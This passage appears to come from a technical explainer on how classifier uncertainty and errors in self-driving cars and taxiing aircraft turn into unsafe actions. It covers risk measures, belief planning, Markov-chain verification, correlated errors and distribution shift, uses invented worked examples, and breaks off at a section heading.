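Suppose half the training images show impassable roads, but only 1% of the roads the machine approaches in use are impassable. Correcting for this difference reduces a stated 20% probability that a road is impassable to 0.25%, and the right action changes from stopping to continuing. The correction assumes that only the proportions differ, and that impassable and passable roads each look the same in use as they did in training.

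### Capping the probability of harm

Some engineers are reluctant to put a price on an injury and weigh it against a delay. A *chance constraint* sets an upper limit $\delta$ on the probability of harm, and the controller chooses the cheapest action within it:

$$\min_a \; \sum_k p_k \, C(a, k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{harm} \mid a) \le \delta$$

If entering deep water at any speed counts as harm, continuing and slowing both cause harm with probability $p$. Under a 1% cap, the car would still continue below 0.28% and slow between 0.28% and 1%, but it would stop above 1% instead of above 2.6%. In the misjudged group, where the stated probability is 2%, it would stop, which happens to be the right action. With the same fivefold error at a stated 0.5%, the car would slow, and the true probability of harm would be 2.5%, which is above the cap.

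Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints, which cap the probability of harm, suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions. They object that a cap does not distinguish degrees of harm. If the penalty for entering the water at full speed rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the cap would not change, because the probability of harm would be the same. Caps also apply to one decision at a time. A fleet that makes 100,000 approaches could stay within the 1% limit on each one and still drive into deep water 1,000 times.

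When an obstacle's position is uncertain, a planner can turn the cap on risk into a safety margin. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) describes a driving system that enlarges each obstacle until the margin covers the position error with a chosen probability, then avoids the enlarged shape as if its edges were certain. Suppose the error in the car's estimate of where the deep water begins follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre (an invented figure). To keep the chance of overrunning the edge to 5%, the planner must treat the water as starting 0.8 metres nearer. For 0.1%, the margin is 1.5 metres. If large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, both margins are too small.

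### Averaging the worst outcomes

Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be reassured to hear that a car, on average, does not crash. Engineers can raise the penalty for a crash in the car's cost function until it drives cautiously, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily becomes "cost function hacking". Planning for the worst case does not work either, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash could not drive at all.

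*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_s(Z)\, ds, \qquad \text{VaR}_s(Z) = \min\{z : \Pr(Z > z) \le s\}$$

$Z$ is the uncertain cost of an action, and $\text{VaR}_s$, the *value at risk*, is the smallest cost that $Z$ exceeds with probability at most $s$. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. CVaR has all six properties that Majumdar and Pavone propose any sensible measure of risk should have. One is that if one car's cost is no higher than another's in every kind of weather, the first car can't count as riskier.

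Suppose the car uses $\alpha = 20\%$ and the classifier outputs a probability of 2%. If the car slows, the worst 20% of outcomes is made up of a 2% chance of a loss of 300 and an 18% chance of a loss of 2, for a weighted average of 31.8. If it stops, the average is 10, so the car stops.

The figure of 31.8 is also the true expected cost of slowing in the misjudged group. The two match because averaging over the worst fifth gives the worst outcomes five times their stated weight, and the classifier had understated the risk by the same factor. CVaR can therefore protect against overconfidence up to a limit that the designers set with $\alpha$.

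This protection adds a large cost because it also applies when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the fleet also makes 90,000 approaches where the stated chance is 0.1% and is correct. The expected-cost rule lets the car continue, at a cost of 1 per approach. CVaR at 20% makes the car slow down, at a true cost of 2.3 per approach. Over all 90,000 approaches, slowing adds about 117,000 units, five times what the fleet saves by stopping in the misjudged group. With these invented costs, finding and correcting the wrong 2% would be much better.

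The table shows the action each rule selects at four stated probabilities.

| Stated chance that the road is impassable | Most likely value | Lowest expected cost | Expected cost with 1% cap on harm | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Continue | Continue | Continue | Slow |
| 0.5% | Continue | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| 2% | Continue | Slow | Stop | Stop |
| 40% | Continue | Stop | Stop | Stop |

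### Looking again before deciding

The rules so far treat the decision as final, but a car that eases off gets a closer look at the water. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical model of such problems, in which the true state is hidden and actions affect what the machine can observe. The controller keeps a *belief* $b$, a probability for each possible state $s$. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it updates the belief:

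$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$T$ is the probability that the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, and $O$ is the probability of the observation in the new state. The lowest achievable expected cost from a belief, $V(b)$, includes the cost of the next action and everything that may follow:

$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s)\, C(a, s) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b') \Big]$$

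The second sum gives information a value, so an action that has a worse immediate result can still be the best choice if the next observation is likely to improve the next decision.

Suppose the car can take a closer reading, which adds 2 to its loss, and then choose again from the same three actions. The reading gives an alarm on 90% of impassable roads and 5% of passable ones (these figures are also invented). If the probability that the road is impassable starts at 2%, an alarm raises it to 27% and the car stops. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 0.21% and the car continues. The expected loss, including the reading, is about 4.5, compared with 7.96 for slowing at once.

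The second look also reduces the loss from a wrong starting belief. If the true rate is 10%, the same plan has an expected loss of 12.45, compared with 9 for stopping at once and 31.8 for slowing.

To build a controller that plans over beliefs, designers must know how often the classifier gives each reading for each true value, and how much each reading depends on the last. A predicted distribution alone doesn't provide this information. If the same glare misled two readings in a row, the second would add little. The computation also grows quickly with the number of steps considered. With three actions and two possible readings at each step, looking ten steps ahead gives about 60 million sequences, so practical planners have to approximate.

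### EVORA: from ground traction to a route

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete system that learns a distribution for traction and plans with it. Traction is the ratio of the speed a robot achieves to the speed its controller commands. A value of 1 means no slip, and 0 means the robot is stuck.

A person drives the robot over varied ground to collect training data, while the robot records its traction and builds a map of heights and terrain types. A neural network then learns to predict the probability of each traction bin for each patch of the map. The planner tests used 20 bins. The full distribution matters because two bushes can look alike even though one bends under the wheels and the other stops the robot, and their average traction would describe neither.

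Cross-entropy, the usual training penalty, does not depend on the order of the bins. Suppose the true traction is in the lowest of three bins, and the network gives that bin 60%. The penalty is the same whether the other 40% is in the middle bin or the highest. Cai and colleagues add a penalty based on the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far probability would have to move to match the truth. In its basic form, it compares running totals:

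$$\sum_{j=1}^{B} \Big( \sum_{i \le j} p_i - \sum_{i \le j} y_i \Big)^2$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $p_i$ the predicted probability of bin $i$, and $y_i$ its observed share. The penalty is 0.16 when the 40% is in the middle bin and 0.32 when it is in the highest bin. The same kind of penalty would suit water depth, since mistaking deep water for dry road is worse than mistaking it for shallow water.

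The planner generates many random sequences of commands (1,024 in the simulations), predicts where each would take the robot, and favours those that reach the goal soonest. For these predictions, it replaces the uncertain traction with its average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose a bush has an equal chance of giving a traction of 0.9 or 0.1 (invented figures). The mean is 0.5, but the average over the worst 80% is 0.4. At a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, ten metres of bushes would then count as 25 seconds of travel instead of 20, so the planner may prefer a detour.

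This shortcut avoids the stricter method of computing the CVaR of the total cost, which requires simulating each command sequence on many randomly drawn traction maps. On the same computer, the stricter planner could update its plan 15 times a second, while planners that did not draw maps could update theirs over 50 times a second. The shortcut works only because low traction nearly always makes a trip slower. Cai and colleagues caution that other machines and tasks may lack such a simple relationship.

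A separate part of the network estimates how closely each patch resembles the training data, and the planner adds a penalty for unfamiliar ground. In a simulation built from data on two forests, avoiding such ground raised the success rate by up to 30%. *PIETRA* (2024), a follow-up, instead switches to a physical model of the terrain when the input is unfamiliar.

Cai and colleagues also tested EVORA on two real robots. After ten minutes of training data, a model car about 33 cm long raced around an indoor track where it could take a shortcut through artificial plants or a detour. Over five races of two laps, the planner with $\alpha = 0.8$ had the best times and finished every race. With $\alpha = 1$, which uses the mean traction, the car turned too late for the shortcut. In an outdoor test, a four-legged Spot robot with five minutes of training data crossed grass and bushes. The best setting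 over six trips was $\alpha = 0.9$. Where the vegetation was much taller than in training, people had to rescue the robot only when it did not avoid unfamiliar ground.

More caution did not always help. In simulation, a very low $\alpha$ made the robot's predicted paths so short that it sometimes got stuck without finding a way to the goal. In the hardest simulated setting, where vegetation covered 70% of the central zone, a simple penalty on all vegetation gave the highest success rate, though the CVaR planners could reach the goal faster.

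The real-world tests were few, and the robots moved at no more than 1.5 metres per second, so the results are weak evidence about cars. The planner scored routes by travel time, with separate penalties for obstacles. EVORA does show that a full distribution can lead to better routes than an average, even with a few minutes of data. But it depends on a separate program to identify the terrain, and Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail if changes in light or season cause that program to misidentify the terrain.

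### When no probability passes from perception to control

All these rules require an explicit interface, a point in the software where perception passes a description of the surroundings to the controller. An *end-to-end* system may not have one. Its developers train a network, or several networks together, to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes two stages of training, in which the network first learns to copy human drivers and then improves through rewards for good outcomes.

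An end-to-end network has no separate values for the probability of deep water and the cost of entering it. Both affect the action only through the network's weights. If engineers learned that slowing before deep water was twice as costly as they had assumed, they could change 300 to 600 in the table of costs, and the threshold for stopping would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%. With the network, they would have to change the training examples or rewards, then test whether the car now stopped more often.

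Elluswamy (2025), Tesla's head of AI software, argues in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* for giving up the interface between perception and planning. He calls this boundary "very ill-defined" and says that it can lose critical information and that uncertainty is hard to carry across it. He also argues that engineers can't write down what people want from a driver. In one of his examples, a Tesla moves into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. The right choice depends on how unpleasant the puddle is, how far the car can see and whether anything is coming.

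The two-column cost table doesn't include an oncoming lane, and adding one would mean assigning values to many more combinations. But Elluswamy's example is an easy case, with good visibility and no traffic, and it doesn't show how the car would judge a flood. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his claim that training on human driving gives the cars human values. Such training could also pass on human mistakes, such as misjudging flooded roads.

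Waymo defends explicit checks in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which argues that a pure end-to-end system's decisions are hard to understand. Waymo's cars therefore have a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. Neither source gives figures comparing such systems with that standard. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

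Waymo's and Tesla's designs are more similar than this dispute suggests. Waymo has largely replaced its many specialised modules with fewer, larger models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end, whose parts exchange *embeddings*, long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layout, which the car uses for safety checks. Elluswamy says Tesla's network can also output objects, road edges and the space they occupy, but that only the control actions matter in the car.

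These extra outputs help engineers investigate a fault, but they are weaker than a true interface. A network could correctly label deep water and still plan a path through it, because nothing forces the path to depend on the label. An independent check can prevent this only if it uses the label and can overrule the path. If the check relies on the same faulty perception, it may miss the mistake.

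An explicit interface also lets engineers test perception and control separately. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses using data to define what a learned component must deliver, so that safety reviewers can approve that component separately. The paper predicts that current versions of this approach will reach their limits in fully autonomous driving. The quality of perception a controller needs depends on the situation, which the car can assess only through perception.

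The value of an explicit interface depends partly on whether a person is supervising the car. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* argues that end-to-end learning is displacing modular designs, but its commercial case rests on cars with a human safety supervisor. A supervisor who sees a flooded road can brake regardless of what the network has computed. An empty car has no such backup, so an explicit probability of deep water, with a threshold that engineers can inspect, is more valuable there.

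## How does a classification error become an unsafe action?

A classification error does harm through the action it leads to. If the classifier labels deep water as shallow from 100 metres away and corrects itself a second later, the error doesn't change how the car drives. The same error at 40 metres can put the car in the water. So two equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in safety, and the same classifier can be safe with one controller and dangerous with another.

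### Forty metres to stop

A car that brakes steadily from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The car in the example is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second. Assuming it decelerates at 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 40 metres to stop. If it also takes half a second to confirm a detection and apply the brakes, it needs another 9 metres.

If the classifier reports deep water when the car is less than 40 metres away, the car can't stop in time, but braking can still reduce its speed when it enters the water. A car that starts braking 20 metres from the water enters it at about 28 mph.

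Driving slower shortens the stopping distance and gives the classifier more chances to recognise the flood. At 20 mph the car stops in 10 metres, a quarter of the distance at 40 mph, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose the camera takes ten images, or *frames*, per second and the classifier can first recognise the flood from 80 metres. At 40 mph the car gets about 22 frames before its last chance to stop, compared with about 78 at 20 mph.

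One missed frame among the 22 hardly matters if the next is right, but 22 misses in a row put the car in the water. A miss rate averaged over many drives doesn't distinguish scattered single misses from a few long runs. It can also hide which objects the classifier misses. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of four objects in an image. Its *recall*, the share of real objects it finds, is 50% whichever two it misses, but the car is in much more danger if they are the nearest ones. *Risk Ranked Recall* proposes grouping objects by collision risk and computing the recall of each group.

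### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix gives error rates for single images, but a safety rule applies to a whole drive. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray connect the error rates to the rule. Their method builds a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Each state consists of the machine's position and speed and the true value of the phenomenon, which stays fixed during the drive.

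Write $C(y, x)$ for the matrix entry that gives the probability of the label $y$ when the true value is $x$, and $K(s, y)$ for the state the controller brings the machine to from state $s$ after receiving the label $y$. The construction then goes as follows:

1. Fix the true value $x$, for example deep water.
2. For each state $s$ and each possible label $y$, look up the next state $K(s, y)$.
3. Add $C(y, x)$ to the probability of moving from $s$ to that next state.

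Several labels can lead to the same next state, so the probability of a move is a sum:

$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y \,:\, K(s,y) = s'} C(y, x)$$

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability that the safety rule holds is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that obey it. Engineers write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation with exact symbols for words such as "always" and "eventually". A program called a model checker then calculates the sum, and can do so for chains with billions of states.

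How often classification errors lead to unsafe actions can depend heavily on the controller. Suppose a car is approaching deep water, and its classifier has four frames to recognise the water before the car is too close to stop. On each frame, it independently reports "deep" with probability 80%. A controller that brakes at the first such report fails only if the classifier misses on all four frames, which has probability $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. A controller that waits for two consecutive reports, to guard against false alarms, fails in 10.4% of approaches.

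The second controller's precaution reduces needless braking on passable roads. If the classifier falsely reports deep water on 5% of frames from these roads, the first controller brakes needlessly in 18.5% of approaches and the second in 0.7%. But the second controller misses the flood 65 times as often as the first, even though the classifier's confusion matrix is the same for both.

### A car and a pedestrian

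Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray apply the method to a car on a road of 65 cells, with a spot on the pavement beside cell 57. The spot holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in cell 56 if the spot holds a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. Its speed, in cells per step, can change by at most one at each step. If the classifier reports an empty pavement, the car speeds up. If it reports some other object, the car slows to one cell per step and keeps moving. If it reports a pedestrian, the car follows a plan that ends with a stop in cell 56.

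In the main test, the classifier labels a real pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15, and as empty pavement with probability 3/15. If the car's top speed is one cell per step, it can stop in a single step, so only the classifier's last report matters, and the car stops 67% of the time.

A car that starts at ten cells per step has no room to spare. It must slow down at every step, covering $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ cells. At each of the first nine steps either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, because both labels slow the car. The tenth report must be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

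$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.089$$

The paper gives this product as 0.895, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. With the same classifier, the slow car has a 67% chance of stopping for the pedestrian and the fast car has a 9% chance. The type of error also matters. Mistaking the pedestrian for another object does no harm until the last step, but mistaking the pedestrian for empty pavement makes the fast car fail immediately.

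The paper also varies recall and *precision*, the share of reported pedestrians that are real. Raising one usually lowers the other. The results below apply the paper's formulas to a car that can stop in one step, using two pairs of values invented for illustration.

| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Wrongly stops for another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 95% | 20% |
| 70% | 95% | 70% | 2% |

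The paper's results for a faster car follow the same pattern. High recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when nothing is there, so maximising only one of the two measures cannot satisfy both rules. Developers of safety-critical systems typically favour recall, which makes most sense where a needless stop does little harm.

Precision also depends on how common pedestrians are, which weakens it as a safety measure. The formulas hold only if pedestrians, objects and empty pavement are equally common. If only 1% of approaches involved a pedestrian, the first classifier in the table would have a precision of about 4.5%, even though its error rates for each kind of scene were the same. The Markov chain avoids this problem because it uses separate error rates for each true value.

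### Error rates that change with distance

A single confusion matrix gives the same error rates for objects 5 metres away and 95 metres away. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) build a separate matrix for each 10-metre band up to 100 metres, and the Markov chain uses the matrix for the band the object is in. They also count whether the detector reports any pedestrian in the band, instead of scoring each person, because a car stops for a group of pedestrians whether its detector finds one of them or all of them.

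They tested both ideas on YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, with front-camera images from 85 street scenes in nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Within 10 metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. In images where pedestrians were the only objects within that distance, it detected at least one of them 27% of the time. At a top speed of one cell per step, the computed probability of obeying the safety rules was about 20%.

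Using a separate confusion matrix for each distance roughly doubled the computed probability that the car would act safely at low speeds, with no change to the detector or the car. A slow car makes its decisive observations close to the crossing, but a matrix pooled over 100 metres also includes many harder, distant cases, so pooling made the car look less safe than it was. Pooling could as easily make a fast car look safer than it is, because a fast car has to decide while the object is still far away.

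The low figures can't be applied to current vehicles because the detector was trained on a different set of photographs and used a single camera, without linking one frame to the next. When Badithela and colleagues repeated the calculation with randomly generated matrices, the probability of obeying the rules came close to 1 once the detector found over 99% of pedestrians. They also left out detections of objects that weren't labelled in the dataset, so an empty road never produces a false alarm in their matrix, and the computed risk of a needless stop is too low.

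The abstract of an earlier version, *Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems*, adds that the better choice of detector depends significantly on the planner and controller that use it. A buyer who compared detectors by accuracy alone could pick the wrong one for the car.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

The method has been applied in most detail to TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. From each camera image, the network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the error in its heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) asked how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway by straying more than 8 metres from the line, or to turn more than 35 degrees away from the line.

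A direct proof would need a mathematical description of a 24-layer network and of every image the camera could take. The study replaces both with confusion matrices. The researchers divided the distance into five bands and the heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing. For an aircraft heading straight, the network was right on 4,748 images. It reported a turn to one side on 2,139 and to the other side on 148. The estimated probability of a correct heading is therefore

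$$\frac{4748}{4748 + 2139 + 148} \approx 0.675$$

They combined these probabilities with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, which gave a Markov chain that starts with the aircraft on the centreline and heading straight. The network misclassifies a third of the images in which the aircraft is heading straight, but one error is not a failure. The controller steers slightly off course, the next image shows the aircraft pointing to one side, and the network may well classify that image correctly. For one of the two sides, its error rate was only 4.3%.

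Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities but do not give the numbers. A hand calculation from their published model gives about a 1.0% chance of a heading failure within two decisions.

The study also modelled a *run-time guard*, which rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It uses rules about the activity of individual units inside the network, chosen because they tend to hold when the estimate is off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of rejections in a row it hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. By the same hand calculation, the guard lowers the chance of a heading failure within two decisions to about 0.4%. The study found a very small risk of a handover.

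That last result depends on the model giving each new picture an independent 82.1% chance of passing, which makes the probability of three rejections in a row about 0.6%. But a real aircraft takes its second picture a moment later, from almost the same place and in the same light, so whatever spoiled the first will often spoil the second. The study states its main assumptions, which are that the test images represent those encountered in use and that their distribution stays fixed.

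The network also performed best near the centreline, probably because most of its training images came from there. An error that pushes the aircraft off the line can therefore make the next error more likely, which is an example of the broader problem of unfamiliar conditions.

### Errors that come in runs

All these calculations draw the label for each frame independently, but real causes of error tend to last. Glare or a dirty lens can affect many frames in a row. At 40 mph, the car moves less than two metres between frames taken ten times a second, so consecutive frames show nearly the same scene.

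Take a classifier that misses deep water on 20% of frames. If misses are independent, ten in a row have a probability of $0.2^{10}$, about 1 in 10 million. Now let each miss be followed by another 90% of the time. The probability of ten in a row becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%. The overall miss rate can still be 20%, provided that a miss follows a correct frame only 2.5% of the time. A confusion matrix that pools the frames is identical in the two cases, while the risk of a full second of blindness differs by a factor of over 700,000.

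Runs of errors also change which controller is better, as the next table shows for the two invented controllers that have four frames to recognise the flood. In the right-hand columns, false alarms persist in the same way as misses.

| Controller | Misses flood, independent errors | Needless braking, independent errors | Misses flood, errors in runs | Needless braking, errors in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
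| Brakes at the first report | 0.16% | 18.5% | 14.6% | 6.5% |
| Waits for two in a row | 10.4% | 0.7% | 18.1% | 5.4% |

If errors are independent, waiting for a second report prevents many false alarms but causes the car to miss many more floods. If errors come in runs, waiting has little effect on either kind of error, because the second frame mostly repeats the first. An engineer who tuned the controller assuming independent errors would therefore expect a larger reduction in false alarms than the car achieves.

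*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the taxiing system's images into bright and dark sets and builds a matrix for each. The network estimated the heading correctly on 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. The table gives the worst-case probability that an aircraft strays too far from the centreline within 40 steps, if it has more than a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing along it.

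| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images into one matrix. It describes an aircraft for which day and night alternate at random from one moment to the next. Its failure rate may be close to the average over many trips, since an even mix of fully bright and fully dark trips would fail about 29% of the time. But it is useless to an operator deciding when to use the system, because it doesn't show that the risk is 3% in good light and over half in the dark.

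Splitting the data works when engineers know what causes the runs of errors and can label that cause in the data. Otherwise, they can add the previous frame's error to the state of the Markov chain, so that the next label depends on whether the last one was wrong. To estimate those probabilities, they need recordings of whole approaches rather than a shuffled collection of single images.

### Counting one piece of evidence five times

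Treating related frames as independent can also make a controller too sure of what it sees. The usual way to combine frames multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the road is impassable divided by its probability if the road is passable. Let the car start with a 1% belief that the water is deep, which is odds of 1 to 99, and receive a frame with a likelihood ratio of 3. The correct new belief is

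$$\frac{3}{3 + 99} \approx 2.9\%$$

If the software receives five copies of that frame and counts them as five independent observations, it multiplies the odds by $3^5 = 243$, and the belief jumps to

$$\frac{243}{243 + 99} \approx 71\%$$

Under the invented costs used for the decision rules, the car stops when its belief is above 2.6%, so it would stop at either 2.9% or 71%. From 2.9%, one frame of equally strong opposing evidence brings the belief back below the stopping threshold. From 71%, it takes five such frames, so the car may wait in front of a passable puddle for longer than it should.

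Overcounting reassuring evidence is more dangerous than overcounting alarming evidence. If a car initially estimates a 10% chance that the water is deep, one reassuring frame with a likelihood ratio of one third should lower the estimate to 3.6%, and the car stops. If the same frame is counted five times, the estimate falls to 0.05%, and the car continues at full speed into water that still has a 3.6% chance of being deep.

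Ten frames a second therefore provide much less information than ten independent observations. With the invented persistence value above, the correlation between two frames falls below 5% only when they are 23 frames apart. At 40 mph the car travels 41 metres in that time, which is about the distance between where the flood first comes into view, 80 metres away, and the last point for braking. The 22 frames over that distance provide little more information than two independent observations.

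To combine frames, software must also recognise the same object from one frame to the next. If the object's label keeps changing, the software can lose the connection between frames, as happened before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona.

### Searching for the errors that matter

A classifier makes far more errors than engineers can study one by one, and most of them are harmless. *Falsification* is a search, usually in simulation, for a case in which the whole machine breaks its safety rule. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) used it to find which errors of a learned component can make the machine unsafe. Their method first simulates the machine with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. If the machine is safe with the first and unsafe with the second, its safety in that situation depends on the classifier's answer, and the search for misclassified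 images can concentrate on such situations.

The comparison separates three kinds of approach in the car example. If a bend hides the flood until the car is 30 metres away, the car can't stop in time from 40 mph even with a perfect classifier, so it needs to take the bend more slowly. If the road is dry, a wrong answer leads to needless braking. If the car can see the water from 80 metres, its safety depends on the frames between that point and the braking point at 40 metres. Engineers would then vary the light, the rain and the colour of the water in those frames to look for combinations that make the classifier miss the water all the way to the braking point.

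This kind of search finds failures that engineers can replay and fix. It doesn't estimate the probability of failure, and finding no failures doesn't prove that none exist. The results also depend on how realistic the simulator's images of water are.

Markov chains can also show where to look for failures. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification* also models a small race car that steers by lidar, assuming that an ideal start is likely. The worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% over four right-hand bends, 33.8% over four left-hand bends, and zero over four straights, so a team with limited time would start with the left-hand bends.

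### Measures that take the planner into account

Most tests of object detectors measure how well a reported box overlaps the real object, or how close their centres are. Neither measurement depends on what the car does next. A *planner-centric* measure runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compares the two plans. Detection errors that don't change the plan don't affect the score.

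A planner-centric score is valid only for the planner used in the test, so it must be recomputed for a new planner. It also provides little information about scenes where the planner chooses badly even with perfect information.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also considers simpler alternatives, such as weighting each object by the inverse of its distance. It says that tests in which the detector drives a car, in simulation or otherwise, give the most reliable estimate of how the whole system performs. These tests cost more, and most measures from the last two years are designed to get a similar estimate from recorded data.

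*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe missed detections from unsafe ones. It scores only objects that are in plain view and significantly affect the planned motion, and it compares the corners of the reported and real boxes instead of their centres. A box can have its centre in the right place but be turned so that one corner juts into the car's path.

The safety score in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes into account how long a system needs to detect an object. In its results, a recall of 0.50 goes with a safety score of 0.47, and a lower recall of 0.35 with a higher score of 0.58. Finding fewer objects can evidently be safer if the system finds the right ones early. *EPSM* (2025) scores the detection of objects and lane markings together, since an error in one can worsen an error in the other.

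Both papers state that their scores can't guarantee a safe vehicle. Such scores depend on their designers' judgement of what is dangerous, and that judgement also needs testing. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests its measure by comparing it with the collision rate when the detector is used to drive in a closed-loop simulation. The measure uses simple geometric conditions on the bounding boxes, so it doesn't need access to the planner. Comparing a measure with collision rates gives stronger evidence than arguing that it ought to track safety, although a simulation doesn't fully reproduce real driving.

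None of these scores is designed for standing water, which has no bounding box or corners. A flood classifier would need an equivalent score, such as the error in its estimate of the distance to deep water, weighted by whether the car could still stop in time.

### Simulating the errors instead of the images

Driving a car through a simulated world with its real perception software takes a lot of computing, because the simulator must draw every image and the network must process it. A *perception error model* skips both steps. It takes the true surroundings from the simulator and adds errors of the kind the perception software makes. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes this as

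$$\text{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

where $W$ is the true environment and $\varepsilon$ the error. The formula suits quantities such as position or depth. For labels such as "shallow" and "deep", which nobody can add to an error, the confusion matrix does the same job.

The paper focuses on three kinds of error that it describes as common and significant in practice: random jumps, measurement noise, and a bias that stays within known bounds. They call for different responses. In an invented example, if independent noise makes each depth reading wrong by about 10 cm, averaging 25 readings cuts the typical error to 2 cm. If all 25 readings share a bias of 10 cm, the average is still wrong by 10 cm, and only a safety margin helps. Scattered misses differ from runs of misses in the same way.

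*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) reports that researchers have mainly used error models to make simulated driving more realistic. It argues for also using them to design the controller, since a controller built for perfect perception can behave unsafely when detections fail or labels are wrong. For the flood, that would mean using the right-hand half of the table above to choose between the one-report and the two-report controller.

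An error model can also correct perception during the drive. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a module estimates how far the perceived state may be from the true one and adjusts the steering to allow for the difference. In one simulated run, the vehicle steered much as it would have with perfect perception, except on a short stretch where the track curved slightly more. The module's uncertainty was large there, and the vehicle steered hard. The correction increased travel time on some tracks, and the vehicle still could not finish safely in some combinations of track and weather.

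## What happens when conditions differ from the training data?

A confusion matrix records how a classifier performed on images that engineers collected in particular places and weather. In another season or city, a car's classifier may make errors more often than the matrix shows, and the probabilities it assigns may no longer match how often it is correct. Engineers may be able to correct for this, depending on what has changed.

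### Night rain, storm season and a blocked drain

Let $x$ be the camera image and $y$ the true value, such as deep water. There are two ways to write the probability that they occur together:

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The classifier estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each value given the image.

Rain at night changes $P(x)$, the distribution of images the classifier receives. Headlights reflect off wet tarmac, and drops blur the lens. The correct label for a given image stays the same, so a perfect estimate of $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the image, would still be right. But a classifier trained mostly on images from dry days has had few examples of night rain to learn from.

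A storm season changes $P(y)$, the frequency of deep water. The floods may look just like those in the training images, but the car encounters them more often.

Conditions can differ from the training data even when the images barely change. Suppose a puddle in a dip was shallow in every training image. Then leaves block the drain and the water rises between the kerbs, but from 60 metres away the surface looks much the same. More unlabelled images won't reveal the problem, so the car needs other information, such as a reading from a depth gauge at the site or a report from a vehicle that has just been there.

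| Example | What changes | What stays the same | Statistical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night rain | The mix of images | What each image means | Covariate shift |
| Storm season | How often water is deep | What deep water looks like | Label shift or prior shift |
| Blocked drain | What a particular image means | The image | Concept shift |

One bad evening can bring all of these changes at once, which limits any correction designed for just one of them.

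### A storm changes the right answer

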